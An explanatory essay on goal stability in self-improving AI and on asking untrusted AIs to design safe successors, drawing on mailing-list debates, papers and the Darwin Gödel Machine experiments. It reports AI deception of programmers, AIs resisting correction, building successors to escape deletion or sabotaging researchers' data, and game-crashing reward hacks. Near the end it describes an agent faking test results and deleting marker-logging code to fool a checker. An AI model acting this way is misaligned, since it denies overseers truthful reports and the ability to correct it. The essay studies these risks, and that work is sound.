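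The theorem also requires the agent to find the best action every time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that it fails for agents of limited rationality, whose performance may deteriorate exponentially as they modify themselves. For example, suppose each version accepts a successor that does 1 per cent worse by the original goal, because it cannot detect such a small loss. After 100 modifications, performance would be 37 per cent of its original level, and after 500 it would be below 1 per cent. GOLEM has some protection against this because its evaluator applies the original goal at every step, but its predictor could still miss losses this small.

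An agent that keeps its goal can still be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers intended it to learn its goal gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also does not cover the case where the chess agent alters the chess program to report wins that never happened.

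Real AIs may not have fixed goals to protect. One contributor to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* accepted that an agent with a fixed goal will protect it, but objected that this does not explain why an agent would come to have one. One possible answer, which the discussion attributes to Yudkowsky, is that goals may start out unstable and become more stable over time, because agents with more stable goals are better at steering the future. But that process could make any goal stable, including an unintended one.

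### Revisions that shrink

Goertzel's 2024 proposal allows the goals to change, but by less each time. The AI spends most of its effort on its current goals and some of it on a metagoal, which is a goal about how its goals may change. Let Gₙ be its goals after n revisions, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The metagoal is to ensure that

d(Gₙ₊₁, Gₙ) < k × d(Gₙ, Gₙ₋₁)

for some fixed k below 1. The distance from the original goals to the latest ones cannot be greater than the sum of all the changes in between. If the first change has size D, the total drift is therefore at most

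D + kD + k²D + … = D / (1 − k)

With k = 0.5 and a first change of 0.1, the changes are at most 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and their total never exceeds 0.2. With k = 0.9 the bound is 1, which rules out nothing if 1 is the greatest possible distance between two goals. Making each change smaller than the one before doesn't by itself limit the total. Changes of 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3 and so on keep shrinking, but after a million revisions they could add up to more than 1.4.

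The bound is also proportional to the first change, which may be large. In 2020 Goertzel compared the successive goals of a self-improving AI to the stages in drawing a Koch snowflake, a fractal curve. The first few stages look different from one another, but by the hundredth the changes are tiny. He concluded that an AI far along in the series might keep its goals roughly intact, but he knew of no reason to expect this of an AI that started with human-like goals.

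Goertzel also wanted to use the contraction mapping theorem. According to the theorem, if a rule brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, applying it repeatedly leads to the same end point from every start. He argued informally that an AI with the metagoal would behave like this on average. However, the metagoal limits only how much each AI changes and does not bring different AIs closer together. One controller that protects the plants and another that freezes them could each halve the size of its changes at every revision and still have opposite goals. If they did end up with the same goals, the goals their programmers gave them would have made no difference.

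Goertzel expected random disturbances to keep the changes from shrinking to zero, leaving the goals with a small, steady "tremor". But the bound on how far the goals can move doesn't hold if the changes stop shrinking. If each revision moves a goal by 0.001 in a random direction along a line, its typical distance from the start after a million revisions is 1. Goertzel also described a metagoal that keeps the pace of change near a chosen target. This would let the goals keep up with a changing world, but changes of 0.01 in the same direction would move a goal by 1 after 100 revisions.

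### Choosing the distance and the factor

A bound of 0.2 means little without a definition of the distance, d. If d counts changed words, "reduce accidents" is very close to "reduce reported accidents". If d is the share of past decisions on which two goals disagree, the distance might be zero until the AI finds a way to discourage reporting. A good measure would have to reflect how much people would mind the difference in every situation the AI might meet, which is as hard as specifying the goal. Goertzel listed a badly chosen measure among seven ways his argument could fail, because the AI could look stable by that measure while drifting in other respects.

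Goertzel also considered letting the AI improve the measure, with the old measure judging how far the new one departs from it. Successive measures could then become more lenient, so that the latest scores a change at 0.05 when the original would have scored it at 0.5. To analyse this case, he introduced a "super-metric" that never changes and that the AI does not use. He suggested that if the changes to the goals, metagoal and measure all keep shrinking according to their own measures, they should also shrink according to the super-metric. This needs a further assumption about how far the two kinds of measure can disagree, and he presented it only as plausible.

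The value of k is an assumption about how the AI will behave, and writing k = 0.5 into the metagoal does not make it true. For the assumption to hold, the AI has to give the metagoal enough weight, predict how a revision will affect its goals, and overcome whatever else disturbs them. Ten revisions in which each change to the goals was half the size of the last would be some evidence, but the eleventh might break the pattern by giving the AI a new ability. Goertzel also warned that rare, extreme events could break it, and that later self-modifications might weaken the metagoal. He was looking for a way to bias an AI towards stable goals and did not expect a guarantee.

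Goertzel's latest version measures the distance from the intended goals rather than from the previous ones. In *Goals That Grow Back*, which he wrote at a conference in 2026, he proposed that an AI should store each important value together with the memories and connections it would need to rebuild that value. After each round of change and damage, repair pulls the AI back toward its intended goals. For instance, if each round pushes it at most 0.01 further from those goals and repair then halves the distance, an AI that starts at zero never gets further away than 0.02. If repair is too weak to keep up, the value can disappear even though every step looks harmless.

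People can measure how strongly the AI repairs its goals. Goertzel suggested copying the AI into a sandbox, deleting the statement of a goal or some of the memories behind it, and timing the recovery. Experimenters could use the results to predict how well the AI would recover from kinds of damage they had held back. A reader objected that the method registers any change from the present value, whether damage or a justified correction. For example, if the programmer deleted the traffic AI's "reported accidents" goal, the AI might restore it.

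## Asking an AI that is not yet trusted to design a safe one

Goertzel's later designs still leave people to decide what an AI should value, or how far its values may change. Others suggested giving this work to an AI. They reasoned that if AI is going to outperform people at science and engineering, it may also outperform them at designing a Friendly AI, so people could first build a limited AI and ask it for the design. People would then decide whether to build what it designed, whereas Yudkowsky, in January 2005, had wanted an AI to prove that it would itself keep to its specification.

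### Early versions

The simplest version uses an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. People ask it how to build a Friendly AI and follow its instructions. One commenter on LessWrong turned this into four steps: confine an AI, offer to release it in return for a Friendly design with a proof, examine the design as well as you can, and pray. The AI would also get part of the universe to itself.

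Another commenter wondered why anyone wanted recursive self-improvement. People could instead build an AI that cannot rewrite its own code, prove that it is Friendly, and switch it on. To get a more powerful one, they would ask it to design a successor, verify the successor the same way, and repeat. Nothing new would run without their approval, so a hard takeoff would happen only if they wanted one.

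In a 2007 proposal called *Chaining God*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the company InhibOx, left most of the checking to AIs. People would build an AI simple enough to understand and trust. That AI would build or examine a slightly more advanced one and vouch for it, and the process would repeat up to an AI that no human could assess. Armstrong considered the existing approaches to Friendly AI "either probably impossible or insanely dangerous", and wanted to replace the problem of friendliness with the somewhat easier problem of trust.

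All these proposals assume, to varying degrees, that:

1. The AI is able enough to produce a good design.
2. It is not misleading the people who asked.
3. Those people can judge what it gives them.
4. They asked for the right thing.

The better people can check an AI's designs, the less they need to trust it. With a check that no bad design could pass, they could safely accept designs from an AI that lies. If they knew that the AI was honest, competent and right about what they wanted, they would hardly need to check. The likely case is harder, because people would have some evidence that the AI is honest and some ability to check its work, but not enough of either.

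### Is the AI able enough?

A more intelligent AI is more likely to find the right answer but is also more dangerous to consult. The proposal therefore works only if some level of ability is high enough for the design work and low enough for people to stay in control, and nobody knows whether such a level exists.

People who suggested oracles often thought they could escape this dilemma because an oracle would have no goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. Someone who is asked the time, looks at their watch and says "7:30" may not feel that they are pursuing a goal, but they wanted to answer, and they had already bought a watch and learned to turn their head. An oracle has to decide what information to gather, which lines of reasoning to follow and how to improve its own code. Yudkowsky thought that a powerful search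 for answers would be dangerous even if the AI wanted nothing else. It might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions that are quick to answer. It would also have to remain an oracle through a billion self-modifications, so its goals would still need to be stable.

The argument is weaker for some programs than for others. A theorem prover has a goal in the sense that it chooses which lines of reasoning to follow, but nobody expects it to take over a town's electricity supply, and its work requires no knowledge of electricity or towns. A program that designs a Friendly AI, however, has to know a lot about people, because the design must suit them, and the same knowledge would help it manipulate them.

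### Is it misleading us?

Yudkowsky described how an AI might mislead its makers in an early message to Goertzel on another mailing list, AGI. Goertzel expected to learn about AI morality by experimenting with AI systems, and was not yet convinced that anyone needed a systematic theory beforehand. Yudkowsky answered with the story of a programmer who has two false beliefs. She thinks that rational self-interest is the basis of all morality, and that an AI can improve itself only at a steady, linear rate. The story goes roughly like this:

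1. She builds a completely selfish AI. While it is weak and depends on her for information, it learns that cooperating with her pays. Her theory predicted this, so she thinks the project is going well.
2. To explain why cooperation pays, she has to teach the AI about deception, which some forms of cooperation are meant to counter.
3. The AI becomes intelligent enough to notice her mistakes. It realises that a superintelligence would gain more by turning people into computing hardware than by trading with them, and that its own growth will not be linear.
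4. It makes up a plausible theory about the enormous wealth that selfish AIs and humans will create together, and gives it to her as its current thinking.
5. It works out that she expects an AI about as clever as Einstein. So it offers to design a much better antibiotic if she lets it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has converted the solar system into computing hardware.

Until the end, nothing the AI does conflicts with what the programmer expects. More testing of the same kind would not have saved her, because she was judging the results by her mistaken theory.

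Goertzel agreed this could happen, but said nothing Yudkowsky had written gave even a rough idea of how likely it was. Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't prove it formally, because it depended on the kinds of mistakes people tend to make. He said that every error about AI morality he had come across so far would lead to a failure of this type, and that his conclusion rested on a large body of unpublished theory, which Goertzel couldn't read.

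The story does show that a convincing answer is poor evidence of honesty. Suppose people are 80 per cent sure that an AI is honest. If honest and deceptive AIs would both produce a convincing theory nine times out of ten, a convincing theory leaves them 80 per cent sure. They can learn something only from a test that deceptive AIs pass less often than honest ones. If a deceptive AI would pass half as often as an honest one, a pass raises their confidence to 89 per cent.

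An AI can also give people a bad design without meaning to deceive them. One LessWrong commenter compared this case to Murphy's law, and deliberate deception to a deal with the devil. Ordinary checks will find many of the faults that a careless designer leaves at random, but a hostile designer puts faults where those checks do not reach.

### Can people judge the answer?

In October 2009, SL4's members discussed whether people can test something more intelligent than themselves. Mahoney (2009) wrote in *to-do list for strong, nice AI* that they cannot, because they would not know whether its answers were right. Another subscriber, Luke, gave RSA encryption as a counterexample. Breaking an RSA code may take enormous computing power, but anyone can test a proposed private key. Similarly, finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 and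 97, takes one multiplication.

Mahoney asked what people should do if the AI answered that it would need 10¹⁰⁰ years because no faster method exists. They could not tell whether the AI faced an impossible task or was holding back. He added that nobody had proved any class of problems to be both hard to solve and easy to check. But people can check a decryption key by trying it on the message, even without a proof that such keys are hard to find. They can accept the answers they are able to check and ignore the others.

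A small checker can test a formal proof that only a far more capable program could have found. In 2010, LessWrong readers discussed whether people could accept a Friendly AI from a hostile superintelligence if it came with a proof of its Friendliness. Yudkowsky thought people would almost certainly never be in a position to benefit from this, because they would have to be able to build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it designed was Friendly, but still be unable to build a Friendly AI themselves. His own proof methods were meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions through a billion self-modifications, starting from a fairly stupid program written by fairly trustworthy people. Verifying a finished AI from an enemy would need much stronger methods.

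One commenter compared methods for certifying an untrusted AI's design to space suits for horses, which nobody built because by the time people could reach the moon they also had electric rovers. Similarly, the commenter argued, people who understood intelligence and Friendliness well enough to certify an enemy's design could simply write their own. Another reader thought the analogy was bad because Yudkowsky had argued for years that Friendliness was far harder to achieve than intelligence, so people might well be able to build a superintelligence long before they could build a Friendly one. This reader also asked why certifying a solution should be as hard as finding it. When asked to explain his confidence, Yudkowsky said he had tried to write a paragraph or two but gave up because the explanation was too long.

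Christiano pointed out that any theory of Friendliness should provide a way of proving it for some restricted class of programs. On Yudkowsky's approach, for example, the proof could show that the new program comes from a program X, already known to be Friendly, through a series of changes that each preserve Friendliness. The checker would test each change without having to analyze the finished program as a whole. People would need X and a list of safe changes, so they would already have much of the theory. The untrusted AI would only find a route from X to something more capable, though that would still be a lot of help if the route had a million steps.

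The checker must never accept a bad design, even if that means rejecting many good ones. GOLEM's searcher might find a gap in the evaluator by accident while looking for high scores, but a hostile designer would look for one deliberately. The risk of a hostile designer is also why several people in the 2010 discussion wanted a program to do the checking, since a proof that humans have to read gives the AI a chance to influence them.

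One participant suggested asking the untrusted AI for a textbook on Friendliness, with exercises, so that researchers could learn the theory and build a Friendly AI themselves. Each generation of researchers might then write a new textbook for the next, to remove any hidden manipulation. Someone objected that a book able to take over its readers' minds could also make them write another such book. Another commenter doubted that print could do this. A more ordinary danger is that the textbook's argument might have a gap, which the AI might hide with exceptionally persuasive hand-waving.

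### Three meanings of "provably Friendly"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "provably", which people use for at least three different things. A contributor to a later LessWrong discussion separated them by who finds the proof and who relies on it:

| Who finds the proof | Who relies on it | What it helps them decide |
|---|---|---|
| People, perhaps helped by simple AIs | People | Whether to switch on a powerful AI |
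| The powerful AI | The AI itself | Whether to rewrite its own code |
| The powerful AI | People | Whether to trust it, or a design it has produced |

A Gödel machine finds proofs for its own use. People do not need to follow them if they had good reasons to trust the machine before it started. But a proof that people cannot follow will not persuade anyone who does not already trust the AI.

When an AI proves something to people, the proof must be sound, and they must accept it because it is sound. The AI might give them a valid proof that nobody can follow and a charming explanation that everyone believes. They would then be right to accept the design only by luck, since the same explanation could have accompanied an invalid proof. A proof checker that people understand solves this part of the problem. The contributor doubted that such proofs would matter much in practice to those who wanted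 an AI to work out most of its detailed goals for itself.

The physicist Max Tegmark is more hopeful. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The person then needs only a small proof checker. Tegmark conjectures that as neural networks become more intelligent, it will be possible to turn a growing share of what they have learned into provably safe code. If so, the most capable AIs would also be the best at explaining themselves in a form that people can check, though people would still have to decide on the specification.

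### Did people ask for the right thing?

Mahoney estimated that a complete specification of Friendliness would take about 10¹⁷ bits, enough to fill 12,500 one-terabyte drives. If Friendliness means doing what people want, the specification must describe what 10 billion people want, which depends on what they know. He assumed that each person knows about 10⁷ bits that nobody else knows. He admitted that his own definition was much shorter because it referred to human brains without describing what is in them. It also did not define "people", so it left open whether embryos, animals or future mixtures of humans and software count.

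Luke replied that programmers often use an object without knowing what is inside it, as long as they know how to interact with it. Coherent extrapolated volition similarly refers to humanity's wishes and leaves the AI to find out what they are. Such a specification can be short, but only an AI that interprets the reference correctly can meet it.

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that an oracle that can correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" must already understand "right" as people mean it. Building such an oracle is therefore as hard as building a Friendly AI, and if it knows what people should ask, it hardly needs them to ask it. Yudkowsky thought that clever schemes for getting an AI to solve the problem usually had the original difficulty hidden in their second step. A commenter elsewhere suggested that if an AI is told "Make me a Friendly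 AI" and doesn't ask what the speaker means by "Friendly", it is either too stupid or too unFriendly for the job.

In the 2010 discussion, someone suggested giving the AI only the parts of the problem whose answers can be checked securely. For example, researchers could ask for a formal system in which an agent can approve successors as strong as itself. They can write down the conditions precisely, a proof checker can test the answer, and the AI does not need to know anything about human wishes. A dishonest AI could do little harm beyond refusing to answer.

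People may ask for the wrong thing even when the question is mathematical. Some systems that let an agent trust its successors also let it put off pressing the button forever, and a researcher who had not thought of this procrastination paradox would not have required that the agent eventually press it. But other mathematicians can find a mistake in a mathematical question before anyone builds anything.

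### One successor at a time

The commenter who wanted a series of fixed programs met several objections. An AI with unchangeable source code can still improve while it runs by changing its data or its rules of thumb. It could also write a better AI as a separate program, just as people would have written the first one. And each new design might be harder to understand than the last. The commenter replied to this last objection that people would only have to check proofs supplied by the designing AI. Without a proof, nobody would have any reason to trust the design.

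A critic replied that this assumed the AI would want its successor to have the same goals. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals suggests it would, but the critic wanted a proof before anyone switched on an AI that might become smarter than humans.

The commenter then narrowed the claim. If people learned how to prove a fixed program Friendly before they could do the same for a self-modifying one, they would save time by asking the fixed program to help find the missing methods. The critic thought this did things in the wrong order, because the AI might escape or build something unstable while people waited for its answer.

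The narrower version is much stronger than the original because it relies on a fixed program that has already passed its own proof, rather than on an untrusted AI. The critic's worry is justified if that proof covers only the source code as written, but not if it also covers whatever the program may learn and build while running. Another participant pointed out that people in a race may not wait for proofs anyway. The machine could warn them that their competitors will pull ahead unless they let it improve itself.

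*agi chaining*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes several drawbacks of Armstrong's chain. Each AI can improve on its creator only as far as the creator can still understand it. Supervision at every level slows development, and whenever people restart the chain, they have to begin with an AI they can understand. Armstrong also doubted that the chain would lead to anything near the best possible future, because it would learn only from present human values.

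The chain may also break. If each AI has an independent 99 per cent chance of judging the next one correctly, the chance that all the judgements in a chain of 100 are correct is only 37 per cent. Once an AI with bad goals gets into the chain, it will vouch for others like itself. Milawa prevents this kind of drift by comparing every new checker with the original. The people at the start of Armstrong's chain cannot make such a comparison because they don't understand the AI at its end, which is why they need the chain.

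### The AI's own problem with successors

Each AI in the chain has to ensure that the next one shares its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that AIs would find this about as hard as people do. He concluded that many AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to.

In his example, an AI trained to make paper clips, AI1, considers creating a more capable AI2. An objective function scores an AI's behaviour during training, and AI1's function gives it credit only for the clips it makes itself. If AI1 trains AI2 with a copy of this function, AI2 will get credit only for its own clips, so it will compete with AI1 for the world's metal and be the stronger competitor.

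AI1 could avoid this by having both AIs share one objective function and one score. But an AI's goals may differ from what its objective function rewards. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. The function rewarded only opened chests, but in training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value the keys.

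In the same way, AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while AI2 finds that casting them is faster and learns to value casting. AI2 scores higher on their shared function, but AI1 regards the result as a disaster. AI1 also can't copy its real goal into AI2, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that neither people nor AI1 can interpret.

Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib went through all six possible orders, which fall into three groups:

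| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the risk before it can do either of the others | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Improves itself, then recognises the risk, then learns to align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Learns to align before it recognises the risk | Improves itself as far as possible without a pause | High |

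He thought the first row was by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a more powerful AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicted that progress would level off once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs got to decide. People would then have a real chance to solve alignment before AI advanced further.

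Readers of a shorter version of the argument pointed out that an AI that solves alignment for its own goals has not solved it for ours. Once AI1 can give AI2 the goal of bending metal, it has no more reason to hold back, and people are worse off than before. If the method worked for any goal, people could use it too, but AI1 would have no reason to tell them. One reader suggested that AI1's problem may also be easier than theirs, because a simple goal such as making paper clips is easier to pass on reliably than a complicated set of human values. The fear of successors would then restrain an AI with human-like values more than it would restrain a paper clip maximiser.

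Others thought that AIs could find plenty of safe improvements, such as faster processors or copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib accepted that better hardware is less risky for the AI, but argued that the AI might need to build something like a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. Copies would compete with one another if each cared only about its own output.

An AI threatened with deletion might also risk building a successor. Suppose AI1 values a future that fulfils its goals at 1 and one that ignores them at 0, and thinks a successor has a 30 per cent chance of sharing its goals. Building the successor is then worth 0.3 to AI1, which is worse than carrying on if that would achieve 0.6, but better than the 0 it can expect if people are about to delete it. AIs often face this situation because, as Salib himself noted, people tend to stop running old models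 when they have better ones.

This offers some encouragement to anyone who plans to ask an AI for help, because an AI that fears its successors has its own reasons to study alignment and might do useful work on it. But Salib also suggested that such AIs might try to stop people from building more powerful ones by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code, or producing false results that lead to dead ends. He presented this as a way AIs might save humanity from itself. It is also one more reason an AI asked to design its replacement might mislead the people who asked, even if it wishes them no harm.

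### What AI systems do now

AI developers now give parts of AI research to models whose goals nobody has verified. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), by two researchers at Meta's AI research laboratory, reported that models already create some of their own training data, set themselves tasks and score their own answers, and that developers of the leading models routinely use AI-written data and AI judges. AI that redesigns itself or rewrites its own code was still at an early stage, though several groups were building agents to do AI research on their own. The paper also listed unsolved problems with these methods. A model may learn to exploit its reward, and it is hard to tell how reliably it judges its own work.

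Some research by an AI is easy to check even if the AI reports it badly. Suppose an AI invents a training method and claims it raises a test score by 20 points. Researchers can try the method themselves, and if the score rises by only 3 points, they know the AI overstated its result. Researchers who ask an AI for a design that will keep a superintelligence Friendly have nothing comparable to measure before they build it, so they would have to rely much more on the AI's write-up.

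Expert judgement can sometimes replace measurement, but an AI that produced designs faster than experts could read them would soon take up all their time.

A model can overstate its results without any plan to deceive. It may have learned during training that confident reports get better marks. Salib gives a simple example of an AI learning what its training rewards instead of what its makers wanted. Researchers trained AIs to play video games and punished them for losing, and some of the AIs learned to crash the game when they were about to lose.

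If people score a model's designs during training, it may learn to write whatever they are likely to approve, including when it is asked for a safe design. This does no harm if the graders can recognise every fault, but if they miss some, training will favour designs with those faults. The AI in Yudkowsky's story worked out how to exploit its programmer, but a model could end up giving its graders equally misleading answers just by learning what they reward.

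### Doing the research together

People could also stay involved throughout the work, so they would not have to judge a finished design at the end. Weston and Foerster argued that developers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself on its own and instead build AI that does research with people. They expect this to be faster and safer.

Developers made models better at coding by building tests and training data for it, and Weston and Foerster want them to do the same for research collaboration. People and AIs would choose problems together, design and run experiments, and work out why some failed. They would also jointly develop safety methods and the values the AIs should have. The aim would be better research, whereas some existing "AI scientist" systems try to produce whole papers automatically. Weston and Foerster also hope for an AI with superhuman knowledge of machine learning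 theory, which might help people build provably safe AI.

This arrangement is most useful for finding out that one has asked for the wrong thing. A programmer who specifies only the thermometer reading in a greenhouse may realise the mistake when an early experiment moves the thermometer next to a lamp, and can then change the specification. Many small steps are also easier to judge than one large design, although a series of steps that each look reasonable can still end in a bad design. Working closely with the AI does less to establish that it is honest, because a dishonest AI has many chances to mislead, both in choosing problems and in reporting results.

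Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. People would then be able to check less of its work just as its mistakes became more dangerous. Weston and Foerster also expect that joint research, if it succeeds, will lead to a superintelligence able to improve itself, as autonomous research would, but that people will have had more opportunities to guide it along the way.

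The claim that joint research is faster matters because a developer in a race is unlikely to keep people involved if they slow the work down. Weston and Foerster support it by pointing out that humans and AIs currently have different strengths, and that past advances took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends. They did not run an experiment comparing research with and without people, and their argument from different strengths will weaken as AIs get better at what people still do best.

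## Studying small self-improving systems first

Several critics of the Singularity Institute wanted to study self-improvement by experiment. They proposed building modest self-improving systems, watching what went wrong, and developing the theory of safety alongside them, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to develop the theory first.

### Mahoney's question

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (June 2008) asked SL4 whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement, meaning a simulated world in which agents make themselves more intelligent by some suitable measure. The agents could be much less intelligent than people.

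He ruled out agents that change at random while an outside test selects the best ones, since that is only evolution. He also ruled out agents that are told how to improve. The agents had to work that out for themselves, perhaps by editing their own code in a simplified language. He asked why anyone should believe that humanity was about to achieve full-scale self-improving AI if nobody could build even this small version.

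Mahoney listed arguments on both sides. In favour, he expected computers to match the brain's processing power within a few decades, after which adding hardware should be enough to make them more intelligent. He also estimated that 10⁷ bits of genetic information are enough to build a brain that can learn 10⁹ bits. People can therefore learn a hundred times more information than their own design contains, and should be able to understand that design.

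One argument against self-improvement is that a program cannot output another program of greater algorithmic complexity. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. But a better program need not be more complex in this sense. A short program that searches every line of play in a game could, given enough time, write out a table of perfect moves. The table is hardly more complex than the program, but a player who uses it can move without searching.

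Mahoney also argued, much as he would again in 2009, that an agent would already have to be as intelligent as the agent it was trying to produce or test in order to do so reliably. A weak chess player, however, can tell which of two strong programs is better by having them play each other and counting the wins. This test relies on rules the player did not choose, and Mahoney wanted agents that do not depend on an outside test. An agent that sets its own test may choose an easy one and raise its score without becoming more intelligent.

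### The case for building systems first

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but could not find a clear argument for the Singularity Institute's view that an AI without a proof of Friendliness would probably be a disaster. He reconstructed one in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). In his reconstruction, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff. It will then probably become a common type of superhuman mind, which does not fit the complex and fragile system of human values well enough to keep humans around. Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them.

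In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) did not expect a proof of Friendliness, because it would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of Friendliness. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also require a formal description of the physical world. They therefore looked for ways to make Friendliness significantly more likely than not.

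Goertzel and Pitt recommended that the early stages of self-improvement be fairly slow, with people closely involved, and that AI software and the theory of AI ethics advance together. They also wanted advanced AI soon, before better technology allowed people with little interest in ethics to rush ahead by brute force. They thought governments would not ban the research, because any country that held back would lose out to others and nobody could draw a clear line between useful software and dangerous AI. But building AI sooner gives people more time to learn from weak systems only if those systems do not quickly become strong, which Goertzel and Pitt could not ensure.

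In 2008, Legg told Yudkowsky that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He doubted the Institute would finish first, since it was one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, because that was probably the one that mattered.

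By January 2013, Joshua Fox had made a similar case with Kaj Sotala in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. They argued that the AI designs people could examine, such as Goertzel's OpenCog, were big, messy systems full of rules of thumb, and that a team willing to use such methods would have a decisive lead over one that waited for a perfect theory. Even the Institute's own AI would need compromises when built, they added, and its proof might contain an error, so it would need the same imperfect safeguards as any other AI.

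Joshua Fox compared a 10 per cent chance of complete safety with a 40 per cent chance of something that is 40 per cent safe. The first gives a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, and the second gives 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. He conceded that the Institute would be right to work only on theory if a hard takeoff were certain to follow the first general AI, but he did not think anyone knew that it would.

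### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that he had never seen an informal safety idea that would work. People had given many such ideas a 40 per cent chance when he was sure they had none. He said the usual mistake was to overlook the new risk that comes with each self-modification, which has to be tiny if a system is to get through a billion of them. The first version's behaviour gives no reason to expect a risk that small. If the second 40 per cent in Joshua Fox's calculation is really about zero, the theoretical approach comes out ahead, with 10 per cent against about zero.

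He advised anyone who hoped to add safety to an existing AI to isolate one part of the problem and find a solution they could know was correct. He expected people who tried this to soon conclude that the added part was harder to build than the AI. He had written much the same to Legg in 2008, saying that doing the right thing is the whole of an AI rather than a module of it.

He had noticed that people who warned him about losing the race also wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had already worked out. Another commenter told Legg that there is no point in arriving faster unless the plan leads somewhere good. A third tried to work out when further research stops being worthwhile. Suppose a project's AI has a 10 per cent chance of being safe now and would have a 20 per cent chance in a year. A rival's AI has only a 2 per cent chance, and the rival has a 60 per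 cent chance of launching within the year. Waiting then gives a 9.2 per cent chance of a safe AI (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2), slightly worse than launching now. If the rival has only a 50 per cent chance of launching, waiting gives 11 per cent and is slightly better. A race can therefore justify an early launch in principle, but nobody in the discussion could supply these probabilities.

The discussion under Joshua Fox's post then turned to what should happen if a proof is wrong. One commenter recommended several layers of security, each of which might fail. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of faults, and their misses are independent, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all miss the same faults, 10 per cent still get through, and another commenter expected a superhuman AI to find exactly those faults. Yudkowsky thought a tripwire could be useful as a fallback, but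 only if people abandoned the whole approach when it went off. He considered it suicidal to correct the fault and declare the AI back on track.

A cryptography researcher in the same discussion agreed with Yudkowsky that the problem was harder than it looked, but gave an example that supports studying small systems first. A major journal had published a false theorem, and theorists and reviewers missed the error until a student tried to implement the result. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to trust an informal safeguard in a powerful AI, but it does not show that researchers can learn nothing from weak systems.

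### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that modifies itself and uses test results in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's machine requires. It starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that lets it run commands and edit files. The model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program around it. Each round has four steps:

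1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The outer program tests the child on coding tasks. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

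After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. The machine's changes included ways to edit part of a file without rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Two of the changes leading to the best agent had lowered the score, so a system that kept only improvements would not have reached that agent.

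Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the modifications. It improved early, but its gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the later agents in the full system were better at producing successors, as recursive self-improvement requires. The machine still doesn't meet Mahoney's conditions, because people chose the tests and the agents could not change how the outer program selected parents.

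On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2 to only 30.7 per cent. Some of the gap between the two final scores is probably luck, because a system that tries many agents on the same few tasks and picks the highest scorer will tend to pick one that happened to do well on those tasks.

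More worryingly, in a further experiment, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything when its input was very long. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to fix this. They put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. A checker then searched the model's ordinary text for those markers, because finding one there would show that the model was faking. An agent could score at most 2.

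Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by keeping better records of tool use and deleting faked results. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could then go on inventing results without the checker detecting it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

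The agent changed what the checker could detect, much as the traffic AI could discourage people from reporting accidents. The agent never altered the checker itself, so fixing the evaluator in place, as in GOLEM, would not have been enough. On scores alone, the cheating agent would have ranked above the honest one. The researchers found the cheating because the archive held every change and the code was short enough to read.

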